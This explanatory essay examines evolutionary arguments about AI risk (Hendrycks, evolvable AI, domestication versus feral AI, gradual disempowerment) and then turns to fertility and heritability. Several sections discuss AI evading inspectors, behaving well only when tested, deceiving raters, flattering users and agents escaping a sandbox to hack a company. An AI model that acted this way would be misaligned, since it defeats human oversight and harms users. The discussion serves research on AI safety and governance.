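where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related, which is one half for full siblings. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports him. Between a person and an AI system *r* is practically zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Groups whose members cooperate may also beat other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

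He also doubts that intelligence would make AI systems moral. Even if they discovered moral truths and acted on them, the result might not be good for us. A system that aimed to maximise happiness might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. Competition might also turn systems that can rewrite their own values into something like Bostrom's fitness-maximisers.

These arguments give good reason not to expect kindness towards people to evolve by itself. People could still try to make it pay.

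### Hendrycks's countermeasures

His proposals begin with what developers reward in training. In one experiment, an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. To avoid rewarding a single badly chosen goal, developers could have a system simulate a "moral parliament". If they thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being correct and two rival theories had 30% each, they would give the theories delegates in those proportions, and the system would follow whatever the delegates agreed on.

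Hendrycks also wants safeguards inside AI systems, because a system might learn only to look good during training. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the system takes them. Researchers could also examine a system's internal workings for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

He suggests that an AI "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state, could address conflicts among many systems. This alliance of AI systems would, with human help, stop any one of them from seizing power. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if the allies turned on people instead.

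Hendrycks knows that each safeguard can fail and hopes that several together will catch what each one misses. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous system in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But a system that is good at deceiving people may get past all three for the same reason, in which case the extra safeguards add little protection.

He ends with three recommendations: fund safety research, avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades, and cooperate internationally to "extinguish competitive pressures". He also opposes building systems that can suffer or otherwise deserve rights, which partly answers Sutton's complaint about enslaving AI. The call for international cooperation is the most ambitious of the three recommendations, and resembles Bostrom's conclusion that restraint has to cover every serious competitor.

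### Evolvable AI

Hendrycks treats nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection, because developers must choose whatever keeps them competitive. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher) draw a distinction that he rejects. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may soon emerge.

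In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. A laboratory might produce a thousand variants of a program, test them all and build the next generation from the best ten. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection comes from an open environment. Programs might copy themselves between computers, and those best at finding machines to run on would become common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

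The distinction makes the danger easier to locate because it depends on who controls reproduction, but it is harder to apply to a system that people control only partly. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system can evolve well enough to require special controls.

AI systems could also evolve much faster than organisms, and not only because their generations are shorter. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two other reasons. First, AI systems could inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms, but a copy of a program can start with everything the original has learned. Second, AI systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful accidents.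 If one random change in a thousand helps but one deliberate change in ten does, design needs a hundredth as many attempts.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how AI systems could gain a further advantage by borrowing ready-made parts. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that evolved in quite different bacteria. Similarly, a language model might work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. A lineage could acquire in one step an ability that took another lineage many generations to develop.

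The speed of evolution doesn't determine its direction. Developers could use all three methods to make AI safer more quickly, if they kept control of what counts as success.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns when machines will match or surpass human intelligence. Müller and his co-authors think the danger could come earlier, because an organism doesn't have to be clever to harm or manipulate another. The rabies virus, which has no brain, changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. Even their main critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, agrees in *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

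Rabies shows that a mindless replicator can be deadly, but it has never come close to wiping out humanity. To argue for a threat on that scale, the institute adds in its statement that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to our survival. This step from possible selection to harm is too quick. Bacteria are efficient self-replicators that share our resources, but predators, competitors and lack of food keep their numbers in check. The conclusion holds only if AI systems overcome every such check, including people's efforts to disconnect them.

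If they did, Szathmáry warns, the result might be a new *major transition* in evolution, in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the concept in 1995 to describe a small number of events that greatly increased the complexity of life, such as the origin of cells with nuclei, many-celled bodies and human language. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey explains that some of these events changed only how information is stored and passed on, while others also produced a new kind of individual, made of parts that had once reproduced separately. Calling AI a major transition therefore doesn't settle whether it would harm people, leave them uninvolved or make them parts of a new individual.

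### Why partial control may breed escape

Müller and his co-authors have a stronger argument about people's partial control of reproduction. They expect it to select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose, for example, every program makes ten copies of itself per generation and inspectors delete nine of them. Each program leaves one copy, so the population stays the same size. Then a variant arises that is slightly harder to detect, and inspectors delete only eight of its ten copies. It leaves two, so its numbers double every generation, and after twenty generations it has more than a million descendants. Without the inspectors, both types would leave ten copies and the variant would have no advantage.

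The institute's statement concludes that people must keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised control that is "absolute and complete". The example supports strict but not quite perfect control. If inspectors deleted 99% of the ordinary copies, each program would leave only a tenth of a surviving copy on average. A thousand programs would shrink to about one in three generations, so a harder-to-detect variant would have to arise before then for the programs to persist. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. But a capable AI system might study the controls and plan around them, which smallpox couldn't do.

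Breeding could go wrong even if no system escaped. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which doesn't make the animals any harder to control. Developers mainly want more intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving them. By selecting for intelligence, they might therefore select for uncontrollable systems without meaning to. This is a reason why selection by people might favour harm, which the paper's argument about resources lacks. The analogy with farm animals can't show how strongly intelligence is linked to escape, which is a factual question.

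*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Simple statistics supports this. If a system fails with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of one in a thousand is therefore unlikely but still possible, and it would produce about a thousand failures in a million uses. A system that could tell when people were testing it might fail far more often in use than in tests.

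Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they exaggerate how close it is. They concede that the self-copying AI systems have shown in experiments is not yet a result of evolution. They argue for acting anyway, citing the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good case for monitoring and for restricting self-copying programs, but a weaker one for absolute central control, which could be very expensive and would carry its own dangers.

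### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if no AI system ever escaped or deceived anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other, which they think is easier to overlook, is that these institutions can't function without human work and thought. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

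If AI does the work, that second reason disappears and the first weakens. In the United States about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it. Without wages people could buy less, and strikes would achieve nothing. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, so each loss of people's influence would make the next harder to prevent.

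Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. An invented example shows how relative disempowerment can become absolute. Suppose that people begin with all of a country's income, and that their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy, increasingly run by and for AI systems, grows by 10%. After fifty years people are about 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share of income has fallen to about 2.3%. They might not mind the smaller share, but if the price of land has risen as fast as the economy has grown, their income buys only 2.3% as much land as it used to. The same could happen with energy and raw materials, until people in a very rich economy struggled to afford food.

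Selection here acts on companies, governments and officials. Those that insist on keeping people involved lose to competitors that don't. This can happen even if the AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system obey its designers would not be enough.

The argument that this competition will harm people depends on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. The historical evidence for this claim is mixed. Several oil-rich Gulf monarchies can pay for their governments without taxing citizens' wages, and they give those citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so laws and habits that people establish while they still have bargaining power may last. But even Norway needs its people's labour, so there is no example yet of what happens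 when a country no longer has that need.

The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people remained essential to even a few important kinds of work, they would keep some bargaining power.

### People as parts of a new individual

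In another possible future, humans and AI don't compete for long because they merge. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that the two might come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination. For this to happen, human–AI pairs or groups would have to reproduce as units, with new ones resembling the ones they came from. The merger wouldn't have to involve implants or cyborgs.

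In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Paul Rainey (2026) describes three ways AI systems might become involved in human evolution. First, they might shape it without reproducing, for example by influencing who meets whom. That would change the conditions of selection but would not create a new individual. Second, AI systems might form their own evolving lineages and enter partnerships with people, as different microbes once joined to form complex cells. Third, children might inherit AI systems derived from those their parents used. This would require a reliable rule for passing the systems on, but no change to human genes.

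The inheritance would have to be faithful as well as reliable. If a company replaced every family's system with the same new model each year, children's systems would resemble their classmates' as much as their parents', and selection between families would have no differences in these systems to act on.

Rainey's example of businesses avoids this difficulty. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff to work with it. The new company would closely resemble the old one, and the market would favour companies that produced many successful copies. Employees would keep their jobs by fitting in with the system's routines.

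Rainey draws a warning from the origin of complex cells. One of the partners that merged to form them gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. People might likewise become essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because the partner that starts a merger need not end up in charge. Rainey calls his analysis speculative and does not predict this outcome, and the comparison cannot be used to estimate how likely it is.

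Subordination also need not make people miserable. A mitochondrion has no feelings, and the cells of a body have done well by giving up their independence. People, however, have lives that a successful company or other composite could make better or worse. The composite itself might not have a mind that could enjoy its success. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI composite might be an evolutionary individual but still need further organisation to be a cognitive one. According to a press release on the 2025 paper from the German science news service idw, whether such a merger happens will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

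## The view that AI is bred by people and need not turn selfish

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept Hendrycks's claim that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that AI systems will therefore become selfish. They think commercial AI is more like dogs than wolves. Dogs meet the conditions as fully as wolves do, since they vary, take after their parents, and differ in how many puppies they leave. But people have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result.

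They leave aside a different argument for the same fear, which AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it might try to do both even if it had not evolved. Refuting Hendrycks's argument completely would therefore not refute this one.

### How Darwinian a process can be

Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can still differ greatly. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith compared them by placing them in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions are features that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own qualities instead of luck, and whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success. Typical animals and plants are clear cases of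 Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which multiply without varying, and empires, which grow at different rates but have no definite offspring.

Boudry and Friederich add the question of who or what does the steering, which they consider the most important for AI. Wolves, pedigree dogs and commercial AI models differ in these ways:

| | Wolves | Pedigree dogs | Commercial AI models |
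|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same, with matings that breeders plan | Changes that engineers choose, with partly unpredictable results |
| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | From earlier models, rivals' methods and shared data |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Mostly small | Small updates and complete redesigns |
| What selects | Hunger, disease, rivals and mates | Breeders and owners | Developers, buyers and regulators |
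| Who controls reproduction | The wolves | Breeders | Mostly developers |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when companies borrow freely from one another, because the lines of descent become tangled. This offers little reassurance, because borrowing also helps bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. Tangled descent also can't explain why dogs are tamer than wolves, since both inherit their traits in the same way. Only the factors in the last two rows of the table explain that difference.

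### Control over reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control which of its members reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models fit the definition more easily. GPT-4's developers decided what to build next and what to release, so GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

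Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development involves selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics agree with him about biology, but argue that a forecast of how AI systems will behave must consider who is selecting them. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food leaves more offspring in nearly all circumstances, but a dog that bites its owner to protect its food may leave none, because people choose which dogs breed.

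The same reasoning applies to talk of selfish replicators. We already know that people like cocker spaniels' floppy ears and choose dogs that have them. Dawkins's definition also allows us to say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by producing floppy ears, but saying so explains nothing more.

A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons to kill. The claim is only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and most buyers want AI that is helpful and obedient.

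Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not override what people want from AI. They say competition has made flying much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, though its critics had expected rival companies to cut corners on safety.

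These cases show that competition can favour safety when customers, courts and regulators punish danger, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI. A plane crash is public and everyone knows which airline to blame, whereas a dangerous tendency in an AI model may go unnoticed until millions of people depend on it. The two philosophers acknowledge that a reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in many ways that regulators have not thought of. They argue that this makes AI harder to regulate but does not give selfish systems an advantage.

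### Whether guided selection is natural selection

Some philosophers of biology would side with Hendrycks on the word "natural". *The causes of COVID-19* quotes one of them, Caponi, who says that artificial selection is an example of natural selection, not merely similar to it. On this view, a breeder is part of a dog's environment, much as a hawk is part of a mouse's. One objection is that "natural" was meant to exclude deliberate choice. Boudry and Friederich call the dispute merely verbal, and they are right that we can't tell from the label how the animals or the machines will turn out.

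Darwin drew a more useful distinction in *On the Origin of Species*, between "methodical" selection, in which breeders deliberately aim at a trait, and "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals without trying to change the breed. He described both before discussing nature, and used unconscious selection to lead readers from methodical selection to natural selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, argue that he meant the comparison between breeding and nature as more than a teaching aid, because he was generalising from what breeders had achieved.

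Unconscious selection is a problem for the domestication argument. A farmer who eats his worst hens and breeds from the others controls their reproduction, but he may have no idea what the flock will be like in fifty generations. By definition, domestication requires only this control, but the reassuring conclusion about AI also requires foresight. Companies could fully control which models they copy and still end up with traits that nobody chose.

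### If AI goes feral

Animals that escape human control and breed by themselves are *feral*. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time over many generations. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off ten thousand square miles and lets millions of robots fight for control of a factory that builds copies of the winners. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest, or that AI systems will escape by accident.

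In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that Quillette also published, Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He accepts that eliminating them all would probably be very hard, since each attempt would spare those best at hiding. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems help hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Humans are an exception, having helped exterminate many large animals, but Boudry answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders, while people would have domesticated AI on their side.

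That defence works only if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay loyal. Boudry thinks they could fail only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

Feral AI systems might keep some of their tameness for a while. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though many have thrived there anyway. A reader of Boudry's essay says that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. How long such habits last depends on how much they hinder survival and reproduction, and on how quickly generations pass. Programs could go through generations far faster than dogs.

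AI systems might also escape human control without returning to blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that systems able to redesign themselves would plan their own descendants rather than submit to such a clumsy process. But planning doesn't end competition. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats this kind of self-design as a form of evolution, in which the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their successors. A single system with no rivals could plan as it liked, but many rival systems would face Bostrom's problem, however intelligent they were, because those that chose descendants for any quality except success would lose ground to the rest.

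### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had criticised the domestication argument in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI for assuming central control. When developers publish a model, anyone can copy and alter it, and many users decide which versions spread. Even if the developers select for docility, later users may select versions that can hold people's attention, get past filters or attack computers. They also objected that developers, unlike farmers, select for intelligence.

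Boudry answered that when many people breed something separately, people are still doing the selecting. Thousands of people working separately produced the medieval dog breeds, and they bred dogs in many directions because they wanted different things. A criminal who modifies a model to attack computers is also selecting for what he wants, so the harm comes from him and not from blind evolution. Boudry also argued that greater intelligence need not make programs harder to control. Programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger, and those that easily beat grandmasters are no harder to control than the early ones.

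The two sides also interpret the same experiments differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that keeps an archive of AI coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors thought such methods were moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry pointed out that people had written the coding tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new ones. He contrasted it with Tierra, a confined digital world where programs compete for memory and processing time without a human choosing among them, and where parasites and deception evolved.

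Boudry then condensed his essay into a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". Müller and colleagues replied in July that the threat was "too grave to be left to intuition". They argued that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, people must prepare for the worst outcome in that range. They added that a system that can deceive people gains power over them, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and might use that power to start replicating.

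The reply also relies on intuition, despite its title. It says it is alarming that Hendrycks and its own authors have a "converging 'intuition'" in favour of immediate regulation. Their agreement with Hendrycks is weaker evidence because they drew on his work for part of their argument.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to the appeal to precaution because refusing a technology also does harm. In his view, excessive fear of nuclear power has caused tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He allows that a risk of irreversible catastrophe might justify an exception. His objection therefore doesn't show that AI is safe, only that the argument for precaution needs an estimate of the danger.

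Boudry's deeper objection concerns deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds, and the genes for those markings spread because the trick works. He argues that a language model gains nothing by saying something false after its release, and that whether anyone believes it has no effect on its future copies. This is often true of a single conversation. But before a model is released, raters may mistake a convincing false answer for a true one, and training can then reinforce whatever made it convincing.

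He also argued that AI systems lack the fixed drives of evolved animals, and that without instructions they would sit there "until the end of time". A reader responded by citing a case in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that a system without an animal's drives can do serious harm while pursuing a task that people gave it, though it does not show that the agents had evolved to preserve themselves.

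By then the two sides agreed more about policy than about the danger, since Boudry supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. A letter by Rana and Singh, published eight days after the reply, suggested how to tell whether a system was close to becoming such an agent. Assessors would check whether it can copy itself, whether the copies keep changes to its memory or tools, what produces those changes, what determines which versions spread, and what resources it can reach, such as rented computers. Developers would also have to record each version's descent, as kennel clubs do for dogs. These records would show when a developer had lost track of a lineage, but not what was happening to copies outside the developer's reach.

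### Danger without selfishness

Both sides mostly ask whether AI systems will become selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute that focus in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) list Ramsey and Tao among those who warn that AI may evolve out of control, so the two are not defending the domestication view.

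Even if breeding AI does not produce selfish, power-hungry machines, it could still produce harmful ones. The poisonous potato harms the person who eats it, whether or not it is selfish. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, charging AI agents for the length of their answers led to agents that were bad at arithmetic, although the rules did not reward mistakes. If selection can spoil a useful trait in this way, it could spoil honesty or caution too.

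*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich but gives an example of such a harm. It argues that AI tends to be submissive and flattering because developers select it for usefulness. This is roughly the obedience buyers asked for, but a chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm a disturbed person's beliefs until they become delusions. The paper links this to cases of psychosis and suicide.

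### Accidents, appearances and rival breeders

Breeders have often produced traits they did not want. Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They use the case to argue that AI's opacity is nothing new, since farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing how heredity worked. That is true, but the farmers' mistakes did limited harm, because a bad potato poisons only a few people before the breeder discards the rest.

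Breeding can even produce selfishness by accident. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in groups and breeds from the hen that lays most in each cage. If some hens lay more because they drive the others away from the food, he will end up breeding more aggressive hens. He can avoid this by breeding from all the hens in the most productive cages. The geneticist William Muir tried this in the 1990s, and within a few generations far fewer birds were dying. The example supports both sides, since it shows that selection by people can produce selfishness and that people can correct this by changing how they select.

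A simple model from animal breeding shows how selecting AI systems for intelligence could also make them more resistant to control. Let *r* be the correlation between a system's intelligence and its resistance to control, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together. Suppose new systems fully inherit both traits and *r* stays constant. If developers select only for intelligence, then each time average intelligence rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much systems differ), average resistance rises by *r* standard deviations. At *r* = 0.3, ten such increases in intelligence raise resistance by three standard deviations.

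Developers could instead subtract *r* times a model's resistance from its intelligence and choose the models with the highest result. Resistance would then stay level, and intelligence would grow more slowly, at

√(1 − *r*²)

times the original rate. If *r* is 0.3, they lose about 5% of their speed. If it is 0.9, they lose about 56%. Boudry's chess programs suggest a correlation near zero, but a chess program can only choose moves. Nobody knows the figure for systems that can write software, use computers and talk people into things.

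The method also requires developers to measure resistance, and they can measure only what they see. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that understands what its breeders want and hides its selfishness until they release it. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. For selfishness to evolve gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to the case of deliberate deception, but a system can look obedient without intending to deceive, just as a stick insect resembles a twig without planning to fool birds. If a model happens to behave well when people are checking and badly when they are not, ordinary testing will favour it over one that misbehaves during tests.

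Boudry can answer that companies keep testing their models. When users find that a model misleads them, the company retrains it, and newer models do better on tests of whether they behave as people intend. These improvements show that companies have reasons to pay for good behaviour, but not how much bad behaviour the tests miss.

Breeders are also under selection. A company that accepts the 56% loss in the example may not survive to release another model if its rivals refuse. Boudry's point about variety among breeders helps less here, because people wanted dogs for hunting, herding and companionship, while most AI companies want greater intelligence at a lower price. His and Friederich's best reply is their comparison with aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can gain an advantage by skipping inspections, because regulators would ground its planes. Regulators could do the same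 for AI if they could detect skipped tests and had power over every company that might profit from skipping them.

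## Is the human exception lasting? The evidence from birth rates

Contraception is the best large-scale example of people defying their genes. Most couples in rich countries could raise more children than they do, but they stop because they want other things. If their descendants go on doing this indefinitely, humans will really have escaped the replicators. But the contraceptive pill came into use only about two generations ago, so small families may persist only because selection has not yet had time to act against them.

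### How far births have fallen

Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the rate has already dropped below replacement, and they expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does (their paper is reported in Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They warn that the statistics are too imprecise to show in which year the rate fell below replacement (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

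Many rich countries fell below the replacement rate long ago. Japan's fertility rate fell to 1.14 children per woman in 2025, its tenth fall in a row, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Germany's fell to 1.32, the lowest since 1997, according to the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*. The United States had 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, nearly 23% below the 2007 figure, according to The Straits Times' *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall* (2026).

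Nobody is sure why birth rates have fallen. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) lists the usual explanations: women took paid jobs, incomes rose, fewer children died young, and contraception improved. In the United States, experts at first blamed the recession of 2007–2009, but births kept falling long after it ended. Some of the fall comes from women having children later. Nearly half of American women are now childless at 30, compared with 18% in the 1970s, according to *US fertility rate fell to record low in 2025, extending long-term decline* (Anews, 2026). Postponed births may still happen, but so far the rise in births to older women has not made up for the drop among younger women.

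People who choose small families leave fewer descendants, so their choice is a real case of vehicles not maximising copies of their genes. The studies that Collins and Page review count against the possibility that parents of one or two children raise them so well that they end up with more grandchildren. In one study, the number of grandchildren men had rose almost in proportion to their number of children. Another found that the genetic influences on the two numbers are the same.

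### The dream time

Bostrom calls the present situation an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Our ancestors did not need to want descendants, because the desire for sex and the urge to care for babies were enough to produce them. With contraception, those drives are no longer enough. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, but hardly any men do.

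Bostrom argues that if technology and society were "magically frozen" in their present state, human desires would probably evolve to fit them. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change might have a similar effect sooner, through beliefs that favour large families.

Robin Hanson made a similar argument in a 2009 essay, "This is the Dream Time". He expects our distant descendants to live much as our distant ancestors did, close to subsistence and with habits that suit their circumstances. During a short period in between, people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and unadaptive values without suffering much for it. He gave small families as an example, and pointed to groups like the Hutterites that were already growing much faster than everyone else. Looking back in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson says he had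 given little thought to how behaviour might keep changing within the dream time, or to how painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

Both arguments assume that children take after their parents in whatever leads to large families. If they do, Lewontin's conditions hold and selection follows.

### Whether the wish for children is inherited

Researchers estimate the influence of genes mostly by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins have more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. They use it to calculate *heritability*, the share of the variation within a population that comes from genetic differences.

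In a study of Danish twins that Collins and Page describe, the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before birth rates began to fall, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. This makes sense if few couples limited their families at first. Once people could choose, differences in how many children they wanted began to affect how many they had. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. People probably inherit an inclination more than a physical capacity, since *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* notes that researchers have not found the ability to conceive to be inherited in populations without contraception.

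Twin studies may exaggerate how much genes influence the number of children people have. They exclude people without siblings, and they assume that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* avoided both problems by comparing the DNA of unrelated women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation in how many children the women had. This method misses rare variants, so the true figure may well lie between 10% and the twin estimates.

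Geneticists have also looked for selection directly. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) compared the family histories of 109,120 Icelanders with a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants linked to staying longer in school. Kong and colleagues found that people with high scores had fewer children, mainly because they started later, and that the effect was stronger in women. It remained after they allowed for how much schooling people had actually had. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic component might be falling two to three times as fast.

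Even at three times that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take more than three centuries. Meanwhile, Icelanders came to spend far longer in school than their great-grandparents had, so changes in society far outweighed the genetic trend. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, a British study of 409,629 people, found shifts of similar size. Average scores for several of the 33 traits it covered moved by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years. Emigration, or differences in who volunteered, could account for some of that.

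These results show that selection continues in countries with modern medicine and contraception, but not that it favours a love of children. In Iceland it favoured starting a family early, which people may do for reasons other than an interest in children.

### What the breeder's equation predicts

Animal breeders have a formula for how fast a trait changes:

response = heritability × selection differential

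The response is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential is the average among parents, with each parent counted once per child, minus the average of the whole parental generation.

Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. Three of the six children belong to the mother of three, two to the mother of two and one to the mother of one, so the average child grows up in a family with (3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 6, or about 2.3, children. The childless woman has no children to inherit her traits, so she doesn't count toward this second average. The selection differential is the gap between the two averages, about 0.8 of a child.

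Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that would result if births fell on women at random. The differential is then exactly one child, whatever the average. They take a heritability of 0.3, so the response is

0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation

A country where women average 1.5 children would reach 1.8 in the next generation and 2.1, roughly replacement level, in the one after. At 30 years per generation, that takes 60 years. With a heritability of 0.1, the estimate from unrelated women, it would take 180 years.

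Collins and Page put this response into the UN's population model, replacing the assumption that fertility in low-fertility countries settles around a long-term average. Projected world fertility at the end of the century was then 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and North America's was 2.67 instead of 1.85. The projection for world population in 2100 was 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance of levelling off before then.

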